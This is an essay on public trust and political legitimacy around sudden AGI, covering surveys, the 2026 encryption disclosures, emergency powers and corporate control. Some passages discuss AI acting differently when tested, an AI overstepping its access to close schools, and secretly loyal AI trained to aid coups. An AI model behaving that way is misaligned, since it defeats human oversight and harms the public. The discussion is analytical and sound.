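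The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ideally people trust those who are trustworthy, but that trust can be misplaced or wrongly withheld. For example, investors trust swindlers, and patients sometimes distrust a good doctor.

More trust is not always better, because the public needs to reject false assurances about AGI as well as believe a true warning to disconnect a dangerous system. Busuioc and Maggetti (2026), cited in Flanders and Nungsari's *Conditional Values* (2026), argue that governments should aim for calibrated trust, which depends on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness, rather than for as much trust as possible. An advertising campaign that made people trust an AI company more, without changing how the company behaved, would bring their trust closer to what the evidence supports only if they had been too suspicious before.

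### Who could check whom

The public would have to judge developers mainly by their conduct, and conduct is better evidence when it goes against a developer's immediate interests. A company interested only in profit would be less likely to publish an embarrassing test result or give up revenue to fix a fault, though it might occasionally do so to improve its reputation. Auditors could check whether a developer followed its own safety rules, provided the auditors themselves chose what to examine. Courts and whistleblowers could reveal some of what the auditors missed. Ordinary citizens could check almost none of this, so their trust in a developer would depend largely on their trust in its auditors.

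The most useful evidence of a government's credibility would be whether its officials had told the truth about earlier incidents, including embarrassing ones, and given reasons that outsiders could examine. Legislatures, courts, public auditors and journalists can investigate this, although secrecy makes it harder. They would also want to know what else the government wanted from AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has a role in the American review of new models, is also supposed to use them. Defense One (2026) reports that a directive of June 2026 told intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. The NSA's judgements may be sound, but a sceptic could reasonably want a second opinion from someone outside the agencies that use the models.

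Officials could get much better evidence about developers than the public could. They could test a model themselves, read the developer's internal records and compare its claims with what rival laboratories had found. Under a voluntary scheme, though, the developer decides what to hand over. Inspections without notice, penalties for misleading the government, and legal protection for employees who report problems would make it harder for the developer to choose what officials see.

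Officials may already see more than the published rules suggest. A Turkish news report, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, relays a story from Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more extensively than the public knows and sometimes slows their development. If the story is accurate, the government has more reason to trust developers than it seemed to have. But because the public can't see what the agency found or asked for, this gives people no more reason to trust the government.

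The public, governments and the developer itself would all have to decide whether to trust the AI. If it is only a machine, they can rely on its past performance. If it pursues goals of its own, they also need to know what those goals are, and good conduct in tests is weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. Independent evaluators with access to the system's internal workings could check more than its answers, and records from ordinary use would also help. A second AI used as a check might share the first one's faults if it came from the same developer. Even an honest developer could be wrong about its own product.

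A citizen who accepts a favourable government review of an AI is trusting that the developer handed over everything important, that the officials understood it and reported it honestly, and that the AI will behave in use as it did in the tests. If each of these has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all three are true is about 73 per cent (0.9³).

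### What Americans said in 2026

Several American surveys in 2026 covered parts of the question of who would be believed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series with Bentley University, covers trust in businesses that use AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about AI's answers and the people who lead its development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about government, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked about AI itself.

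| Survey | Date and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2026, US adults | 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (31% in 2025) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 30 March 2026, US adults | 21% think they can trust information generated by AI "almost all" or "most" of the time (22% in 2025) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | As above | 5% believe that those leading AI development represent their interests, 47% that they do not, and 46% don't know enough to say |
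| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July 2026, 1,320 US adults | 68% say the government has done "too little" to regulate AI |
| Rutgers University | 5 July to 1 August 2026, 5,154 US adults | 46% are confident in AI to act in the public interest |

The question about interests comes closest to measuring benevolence. A year earlier, 37 per cent had said that AI's leaders did not represent their interests, and 54 per cent had said they did not know enough to answer. The share who felt represented stayed at 5 per cent, so opinion seems to have turned further against the developers as people made up their minds. In the same poll, 76 per cent thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, which relates more to integrity.

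Many Americans use AI without trusting it very much. Rutgers University found that 72 per cent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

It is harder to tell whether greater ability increases trust. Gallup found that fewer people than in 2023 thought AI was worse than humans at driving or at giving financial and medical advice. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly was also somewhat higher than in 2023, despite the latest fall, though about seven in ten people still had little or no trust in them to do so. The two changes may be connected, or people may have got used to AI.

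In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans. Changes in AI itself seem unlikely to explain why confidence rose in one party and fell in the other. A Republican president had replaced a Democratic one between the surveys, so people may partly have been judging who was in charge of AI. The sample was not random, so the exact levels are uncertain, but a sampling problem could produce this reversal only if it differed between the surveys. If people were partly judging who was in charge, an election could change who believes an AGI is safe, even if the AGI itself had not changed.

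None of these surveys asked whether people would believe the government if it said an AI was safe or dangerous. The demand for more regulation doesn't show whether they would, because someone can want stricter rules and still doubt that officials would enforce them or report their findings honestly.

### Does trust in institutions carry over to AI?

People who trust their institutions might trust AI too, because they think somebody competent is looking after it. Flanders and Nungsari call this the stewardship pathway. They call the opposite case substitution, where people welcome AI because they distrust the humans it might replace. As evidence, Flanders and Nungsari cite a content moderation study by Molina and Sundar (2024), which showed that distrust in humans can increase trust in AI.

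Flanders and Nungsari examined what predicts a favourable view of AI, using provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 national samples. The survey asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor overall and among the leading predictors in every sample. Trust in particular institutions was less consistently related to people's answers. Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into eleven groups by their other values and social position. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 per cent across the groups, and most of the disagreement was within them.

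The data can't show which pathway is more common, because nobody asked people whether they wanted AI to replace a particular institution. People can also think AI is good for humanity without trusting it. But the results count against the assumption that people will trust an AI because they trust their government, or distrust it because they distrust their government.

After AGI arrived, distrust of institutions could lead many people to trust AI instead. In a country where people think judges take bribes, many might welcome an AI judge while believing nothing the justice ministry said about it. Their trust could easily be misplaced, because the same ministry would probably choose the system and write its instructions.

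### A secret about encryption

In December 2026 the public had to take a serious AI discovery on trust. On 5 December, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, emails and other private data secret. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American "post-quantum" standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

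Another discovery, which outsiders could check, had just caused confusion. Thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* begins its timeline on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were holding back major cryptographic discoveries. Rumours spread for five days before Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the post-quantum standards. One paper described a faster theoretical attack, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

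Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the government, and more than 20 cryptographers had formed a review group. According to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the group, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and IBM agreed that the attack was not a practical threat. IBM had developed the algorithms behind both standards, so it had an interest in defending them, but this mattered less because other cryptographers could check the same papers for mistakes. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even a formally verified proof does not necessarily have the security implications people attribute to it, so the reviewers had to judge those implications as well as the mathematics.

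Nobody outside a small circle could do the same for the other weaknesses. On 2 December the NSA called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. The agency and two other government bodies also said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption* reports. Both statements can be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but people who wanted to know whether their savings were safe could have concluded either that they were or that they weren't.

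Experts outside the circle tried to work out the rest from hints. According to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*, the head of the internet company Cloudflare told people to be concerned about anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption, but did not explain what he had learned. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the wording of the NSA's advice that certain elliptic curves might be the problem. The next day Google and Mozilla said they would move away from one of those curves.

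CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports some confirmation from Britain, whose cyber agency's chief technology officer said there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use but gave no specifics. This is strong evidence if British experts checked the mathematics themselves, but adds much less if they mostly relied on what the Americans told them. Similarly, a company's announcement adds little to a panel's verdict when both make the same mistakes.

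The companies' conduct also supported their claim. They brought forward their own systems' switch to post-quantum methods from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and would make little sense if they had invented the problem. Reporting the weaknesses to the authorities is also what a benevolent company would do. Their integrity was harder to judge. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but nobody outside could check this because they withheld the dates of discovery.

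Foreigners had an extra reason for doubt, because the companies told one government first. The NSA protects American systems but also spies on other countries. CBS News explains that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere collect encrypted data they can't yet read, hoping to read it later. There is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited the new weaknesses, but somebody in Brazil or India would have to trust an agency that might benefit if their country was slow to replace its encryption.

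The government also had to decide how far to trust the developers. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies did not mention such a request in their joint statement, but argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to the Turkish report, the NSA also asked Google, and it is unclear which companies complied.

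Withholding the methods is easy to defend, because publishing them would help attackers before defenders had replaced the weak systems. Withholding everything else is more debatable. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wanted researchers with a discovery too dangerous to publish to at least name the affected algorithms and explain the scale of the problem. He also objected to the idea that governments should hide alarming news to prevent mass panic, an idea disaster researchers would have recognised. But naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look, which might be enough for someone with a capable AI to find the flaw.

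The companies could have made their claims easier to check without publishing the methods. They could have let independent cryptographers examine the weaknesses in confidence and then named those reviewers, much as Anthropic had done with the lattice papers. They could also have published a cryptographic hash of their findings, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal a document but lets anyone confirm later that it hasn't been changed. During the earlier rumours, somebody posted a hash of one paper's title, and people worked out the title by the next morning. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents this. A hash would have made it harder for the companies to change their story, though it would not have shown that the findings were correct.

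The earlier confusion probably made people harder to convince. When the lattice papers turned out to be harmless in practice, some people accused Anthropic of hype, and one mathematician wrote that the secrecy had caused unnecessary panic. Some critics assumed nothing more serious was going on, but the NSA's advisory came out two days later.

### Whether trust recovers

A developer or government that loses trust in a scandal may regain it. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when this happens. The model tracks people's trust in the AI systems that public bodies use, and how intense they perceive the controversy about those systems to be. Controversy lowers trust, but higher trust also adds to controversy, on the assumption that failures attract more attention when people had expected better.

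For a public in which everybody is alike, the model comes down to three equations, in which a prime (′) marks the next period's value:

*T*′ = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*T*₀ − *bS*

*H*′ = γ*H* + α*T* + β*S*

*S*′ = μ + *H*′

*T* is trust, *S* is controversy and *H* is the accumulated memory of earlier trust and controversy. Trust depends partly on what other people currently think, with weight *a*, and partly on a personal starting level, *T*₀. Controversy reduces trust at a rate *b*. New controversies appear at a constant rate μ. β measures how strongly one controversy leads to more, γ measures how much of the memory remains after each period, and α measures how strongly trust adds to controversy.

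Trust recovers from a shock if the matrix with rows (*a*, −*b*) and (α, β + γ) has a spectral radius below 1. This is the factor by which the slowest-fading part of a disturbance eventually shrinks or grows each period. In the simulations α and *b* are small, so the condition is roughly β + γ < 1. After ten periods, about 35 per cent of a shock to controversy is left if the sum is 0.9, and about 90 per cent if it is 0.99. If the sum is 1.05, the shock has grown by more than 60 per cent.

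This condition doesn't include the size of the scandal or the starting level of trust, so a trusting public could be more fragile than a sceptical one. A campaign that only raised *T*₀ would change the level at which trust settled, but not whether it recovered. Quick, public investigations might do more if they stopped one controversy from setting off the next. However, Lai and colleagues warn that only evidence can show which number a real policy changes.

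The model assumes that who influences whom never changes, that new controversies appear at a constant rate, and that all coefficients stay fixed. It is also linear, so it has no tipping points, and the researchers have not yet fitted it to data. Their simulated publics have five or ten members. The link from higher trust to more controversy is also a modelling choice, and distrustful people might well find more to complain about. The model helps separate how much people trust from how well that trust survives a shock, but it can't predict either for a real country.

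A sudden arrival of AGI would probably break the model's assumption that a scandal can't change β or γ. After AGI arrived, journalists and investigators might search much harder for the next failure each time they found one, which would raise β. The simulations mainly use a β of 0.40 and a γ of 0.50. Raising β to 0.45 roughly doubles both the level at which controversy settles and the time a shock takes to fade. If β rises above about 0.50, trust no longer recovers.

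When Lai and colleagues split their simulated public into two groups that mostly listened to their own members, the groups' average trust settled about 0.11 apart on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.01 when everybody mixed. The split barely changed the point at which trust failed to recover. A politically divided public might therefore regain trust after a scandal about AGI but remain as divided as before.

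Lai and colleagues insist that a recovery in trust does not show that an AI system is fair or legitimate. Trust can return quickly because someone fixed the problem, or because the people who complained about bias or a privacy breach gave up without getting redress.

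## Who would have the right to decide

Suppose a company gives a city a free AI to plan its bus routes. It works well for years, and nearly everyone comes to trust both the AI and the company. One night the AI uses its access to the city's computers to close two half-empty schools and move the pupils to better ones nearby. The plan is good, and the company explains it honestly. Many parents would still be furious, because nobody had given the AI or the company the right to close schools. Residents who think the city council is lazy and dishonest, by contrast, can still accept that it decides about schools until the next election.

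People could likewise trust an AGI and its developer completely, and still object to either of them making decisions for everybody.

### Where legitimacy comes from

An authority has descriptive legitimacy if people accept it, and normative legitimacy if it actually has the right to decide. It can have either without the other. Propaganda can win acceptance for a ruler who has no right to rule, and millions may wrongly believe that a fairly elected government stole the election.

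According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber held that people may accept authority because an order has existed for a long time, because they have faith in a leader, or because they trust that officials follow the law. The psychologist Tom Tyler emphasised fair procedure. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) summarises his research as showing that people are more willing to accept even a decision that goes against them if they had a say and the authority seemed neutral, treated them with respect and explained itself. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished legitimacy based on participation ("government by the people") from legitimacy based on good results ("government for the people").

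If AGI arrived suddenly, no tradition would establish who had the right to decide about it. A consultation that gave ordinary people a real say would take months, and a new law could take a year or two. But an AGI might stop a cyberattack in its first week, and whoever controlled it could then claim a right to decide because of what it had achieved, before anyone else had a lawful procedure ready.

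### The argument from competence

Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out a well-known argument for giving power to a small elite. With an AGI in place of the elite, it goes roughly like this:

1. There are better and worse answers to political questions.
2. AGI knows the better answers best.
3. Whoever knows best should decide.
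4. So AGI should decide.

Anyone who thinks discrimination against women is unjust already accepts that some political answers are better than others. This makes it hard to believe the reply from some democrats that political answers are only preferences. But on some questions, the best answer depends on who gives it. If a library and a swimming pool would be equally useful to a town, the right one to build is probably the one its residents choose. Even if an AI predicted their choice correctly, the residents would not have made it themselves.

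It is less clear that AGI would know best which answers are better. An AGI that only matched people would know no more than a good civil servant. A superintelligence might be far better at predicting what a tax would do, but people could reasonably doubt its moral judgement. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate about giving economists more power, the philosopher David Estlund argued that educated people might share some bias that nobody had yet learned to look for. An AI could also have such a bias, which all its copies would share.

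People would also have to know which AGI to obey. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that citizens of a divided society either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different experts, so no expert gains authority over everyone. If an American AGI and a Chinese one gave opposite advice about Taiwan, knowing that both were widely recognised as AGI would not help a voter in Malaysia decide which to believe.

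The philosopher Joseph Raz offers a possible way round this. On his view, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgement. They don't need to understand its reasoning if they can check its record. That could work well for flood warnings, because residents would soon learn whether the AI had told them to leave at the right times, but less well for prison sentences, because people disagree about what a just sentence is. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, adds that people must be able to judge the record independently, which gets harder as the authority's abilities outgrow theirs.

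### "What makes you boss?"

Even if AGI knew best, it would not follow that it should decide. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". He says to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A patient should usually take a good doctor's advice, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A surgeon who operated on somebody against their will would wrong them even if the operation saved their life.

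Estlund thinks a government's claim to rule must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, though it does not need everyone's consent. Crazy and vicious views, such as Nazism, are not qualified, but many merely mistaken ones are. For example, even if Catholic doctrine were true, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so its truth would not entitle Catholics to rule them. Similarly, if reasonable people could doubt an AGI's moral judgement, its superior knowledge would not entitle it to rule them, even if their doubts were wrong.

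He compares democracy to a jury. Even if a jury acquits someone by mistake, people should respect the verdict and may not punish the defendant privately. The verdict has this force partly because trials tend to find the truth, and partly because reasonable people can accept them as a way of deciding. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate method imaginable.

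The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too, and without knowing better. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that bosses can be legitimate, but only if they have a satisfactory answer to his question. The philosopher Mulligan makes a more serious objection, that Estlund's test would also rule out democracy, since reasonable people can doubt that voters choose wisely. Estlund's best answer is probably that an equal vote doesn't require anyone to accept someone else as their superior, though whether that is enough depends on how badly the voters choose.

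In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts anyway. He thinks nobody should enforce its verdict, and that citizens have the same right not to live under decisions made by incompetent voters. He claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule, not that experts do. Caplan, in Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, finds this argument clearer and more convincing than his own reply to Estlund.

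AGI could raise the standard of competence on which Brennan's argument relies. A surgeon who used the methods of 1900 would be negligent today, and a finance minister who refused to consult an AGI might one day be negligent too. That would be a reason for the minister to consult the AGI, but it would not give the AGI the right to decide. Similarly, dismissing an incompetent jury does not give its power to a passer-by who knows who committed the crime. Brennan accepts that epistocracy may be unjust, and argues only that it is less unjust than letting everyone vote.

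### When delay costs lives

The argument from competence is most persuasive in an emergency. Suppose an epidemic is killing 500 people a day, and an AGI has a plan that would halve the deaths. If parliament debates the plan for ten days, 2,500 more people will die. It seems callous to tell their families that the AGI was right but had no authority to decide.

An example in Estlund's *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005) supports the other side. After a plane crash, a flight attendant helping the injured orders a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Estlund argues that Joe would be wrong to refuse, and that a wrongful refusal does not free him from her authority. He should fetch the bandages when she tells him to, even if he correctly thinks finding water is more urgent. Her training and position give her authority in this situation, although he never agreed to it.

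An AGI might have authority of this kind if it directed an evacuation. But the flight attendant's authority covers one task and ends when help arrives. The passengers can see the crash for themselves, whereas people might depend on the AGI, or on the company running it, to tell them there was an emergency.

Speed also does not always require giving the AGI authority. If a health minister can approve its plan within an hour, about ten people die because of the delay instead of 2,500. Almost all the benefit comes from letting one official decide quickly, and that official can still answer to parliament. Some cyberattacks would be too fast even for that, but a government could authorise particular defences in advance, as electricity companies already do with automatic circuit breakers.

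### A benevolent ruler

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, a superintelligence that ruled and treated everyone well would still dominate people who had no effective way to challenge it.

Rost tests a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, the ability of people to correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. Rost finds structural failures on four of them. Rost thinks better institutions might keep the authority's scope limited and make it resilient, but that two of the problems need new political theory. The first is that people might be unable to follow the reasons for its decisions, and the second is that they might be permanently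 unable to challenge it effectively. Central banks also make decisions that most voters can't follow, but a legislature can monitor a central bank and take its powers back.

These objections are weaker against an AGI that merely matches people, because a group of experts could check its work. But clear recognition of an AGI could make the problem worse. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that if people regarded an AI as superintelligent, their permission for it to decide would become unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement. That may overestimate how much people defer to experts, since few Americans in the Rutgers survey would let AI make even loan or parole decisions without supervision. Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), thinks that nobody should deploy all-powerful AI systems, however well aligned.

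### Why good results might not be enough

Abiri is concerned with descriptive legitimacy and thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. An aligned system pursues the right goals safely, but its legitimacy depends on who had the right to set those goals and whether the people who live with the system accept that right.

Abiri's main evidence is social media. Platforms let far more people publish and organise, yet the public came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that works rather like a court and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company having so much power over public debate.

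The comparison is weaker than it looks. Many people objected to social media because they thought it spread lies or harmed children, so the platforms may have produced bad results as well as lacking legitimacy. Billions of people also kept using them. A benevolent AI might attract less opposition, although the parents in the school example show why it could still attract some.

Abiri proposes three principles for governing AI in ways that people are likely to recognise as rightful. The example of disability benefits is invented.

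| Principle | What it requires | For an AI that decides on disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Bodies that people already accept as authorities make the rules | Parliament or the benefits agency adopts the rules in public, gives reasons and sets a date to revise them |
| Familiarity | People can find the rules and understand them well enough to know what to expect | A rulebook in plain language lists what counts, and a public log records each change |
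| Contestation | People can challenge a decision and get an impartial second look | A tribunal can see the system's records and reverse a decision by a published deadline |

The public could help decide the instructions that an AI is trained to follow. Anthropic trains its models with a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public write such a document. Representative groups of citizens could draft it after hearing opposing arguments, and a legislature or regulator could adopt it.

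None of this would be easy in the weeks after a sudden arrival. People could probably start contesting AI decisions first, because many countries already have courts and tribunals that could hear their complaints. A public constitution would take much longer, and a rushed one might have little public input.

A policy can also win acceptance just by looking lawful. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that presenting a policy as lawful increased its perceived legitimacy, even when the policy was online censorship and nobody mentioned rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. A government or company could therefore make its control of AGI more acceptable by publishing rulebooks without giving anybody a real say, which Abiri warns against as "legitimacy-washing".

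### Emergency powers

A government that lacked the powers it wanted over AGI could declare a state of emergency, which usually shifts power from the legislature and courts to the executive and restricts some civil rights. About nine in ten modern constitutions provide for states of emergency (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, 2022). A sudden arrival would make emergency powers tempting, because passing a law takes too long and existing law might not let officials enter a data centre.

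Some of these powers could be justified. If an AGI were spreading through computer networks outside anyone's control, officials might need to shut down data centres within hours. But governments do not always follow the rules. Bjørnskov and colleagues examined 853 declarations of emergency and classified 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions.

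During the pandemic this pattern reversed. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with more unlawful behaviour. This is possibly because democracies tend to have stricter rules, which a hurried government can more easily break. A good democratic record would not guarantee that a government stayed within the law after AGI arrived.

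Emergencies may also weaken democracy. Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency. If four in a hundred would otherwise decline in a given year, seven would decline during a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent and compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Countries that declare emergencies may already be in trouble, so the declaration probably causes only part of the increase.

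Stronger emergency powers do not necessarily save more lives either. Bjørnskov and Voigt compared natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, taking into account how many people each disaster affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports the same pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use the powers for other purposes. But the pattern was no different when a government had declared an emergency, which makes it harder to blame the use of the powers. Countries with generous emergency powers may be worse governed in other ways. The research is a good reason to doubt that stronger powers would automatically help with AGI, but not to conclude that they would do harm.

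### Why emergency powers last

The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that governments grow in crises and shrink only partly afterwards, which he calls a ratchet effect. His *Government Growth* gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. Wartime measures left behind laws, agencies and court rulings, and changed what people expected governments to do.

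Higgs distinguishes a government's size from its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and its power to enforce its decisions. The figures he gives for government spending as a percentage of GDP measure only size:

| | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 31.4 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 |

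Between 1913 and 1920, government spending doubled as a share of the economy in Britain, which fought in the First World War, but hardly changed in neutral Sweden. This fits the ratchet, but by 1980 Sweden had the largest government of the three countries. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib, argues that most of this growth in government would have happened without wars, and uses Sweden as his example. *Crises and government* (2018) found that government was larger five years after a currency crisis and larger still after ten, which gives Higgs some support outside wartime.

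The ratchet seems to explain why particular powers survive better than it explains why governments are large today, and the survival of powers is the more relevant question for AGI. An emergency office that could inspect every data centre might cost very little and still be difficult to abolish, because its staff would know of dangers that nobody else could see.

### Time limits and votes

A constitution can make emergency powers expire unless the legislature renews them. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. A majority of members can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60 per cent. In an assembly of 400, a governing party with 220 seats could extend the emergency once on its own, but would need at least 20 votes from other parties to extend it again.

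How long a state of emergency lasts depends heavily on who has to act to extend or end it. In the United States, the president can renew a national emergency every year and can veto a vote by Congress to end it. Congress then needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades.

Even a well-designed time limit only guarantees another vote. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act in under seven weeks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020.

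Bjørnskov and colleagues also found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional in countries where a second chamber had to approve them. This may partly be because governments have one more rule they can break. The rule could still be useful, since an open breach gives courts and opponents something definite to challenge. Constitutional rules do seem to influence governments, even those that took power in military coups, according to evidence in Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018).

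When an emergency power to use AGI expires, the earlier situation might not return. Suppose a government lets an AGI run the benefits system for three months, and the benefits agency dismisses 5,000 caseworkers. When the power expires, parliament can legally take the system back but lacks the staff to run it. A useful time limit would therefore also require the agency to keep enough staff and working software to run the system without the AGI.

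### Companies as authorities

Companies already make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI. OpenAI chose who could use GPT-6 Astra first. Later, OpenAI and Anthropic chose not to name the weak cryptographic algorithms.

They had a legal right to do much of this, because companies may generally decide what to make and whom to sell it to. Few people think a bakery should hold a public vote on what bread to make, because its customers can go elsewhere and its decisions hardly affect anyone else. But a company with the only AGI could affect people who had never used its products and had no alternative. Owning the system would give the company control over it, but would not give everyone else a reason to accept the company's decisions about their jobs or safety.

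The company may also have unusual owners. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes how control of the company is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. A holding company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

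If every other shareholder voted to release a model sooner, they would have 49.9 per cent of the vote and lose. That could be an advantage, because investors who wanted quick profits could not force the founders to skip a safety test that delayed a launch and cost money. The trustees also have less financial reason than ordinary directors to put the share price first. Investors know the terms when they buy, so they would have little reason to complain later that they never agreed to them.

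The structure may protect Anthropic's decisions from investors, but the public never agreed to it and has no vote or right of appeal. It would also be harder for shareholders to replace the founders and trustees if they made a serious mistake. Giving shareholders more power would not solve the public's lack of a say, because shareholders vote in proportion to what they own, and a worker who lost their job to AI might own nothing. Abiri's principles would instead require a public body to make at least some of the rules and hear complaints about them.

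Nationalising the company would not automatically make its power legitimate either, because a government's right to rule its own citizens does not give it a right to decide for everyone else. *Keep The Future Human's What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay that opposes building AGI soon, argues that no existing institution could develop it without inviting an attack from rivals. That claim is too sweeping, for the same reasons that deterrence by sabotage might fail.

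### How a small group could seize power

Somebody with an AGI might act without permission. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state. A head of government, military officers or the executives of an AI company might lead the group.

Their argument starts from the fact that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running. In August 1991, for instance, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of this protection.

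Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to obey, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Real officers watch one another and often join the side they expect to win, so their choices are not independent. A few early refusals could therefore stop a coup that looks likely to succeed under this calculation, and a convincing show of AI power could make everyone give in.

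Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI could increase the risk. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone inside a company could secretly train an AI to serve them while it appeared to obey everyone else, and that AI might pass its loyalty on to the systems it helped build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, weapons design or political strategy.

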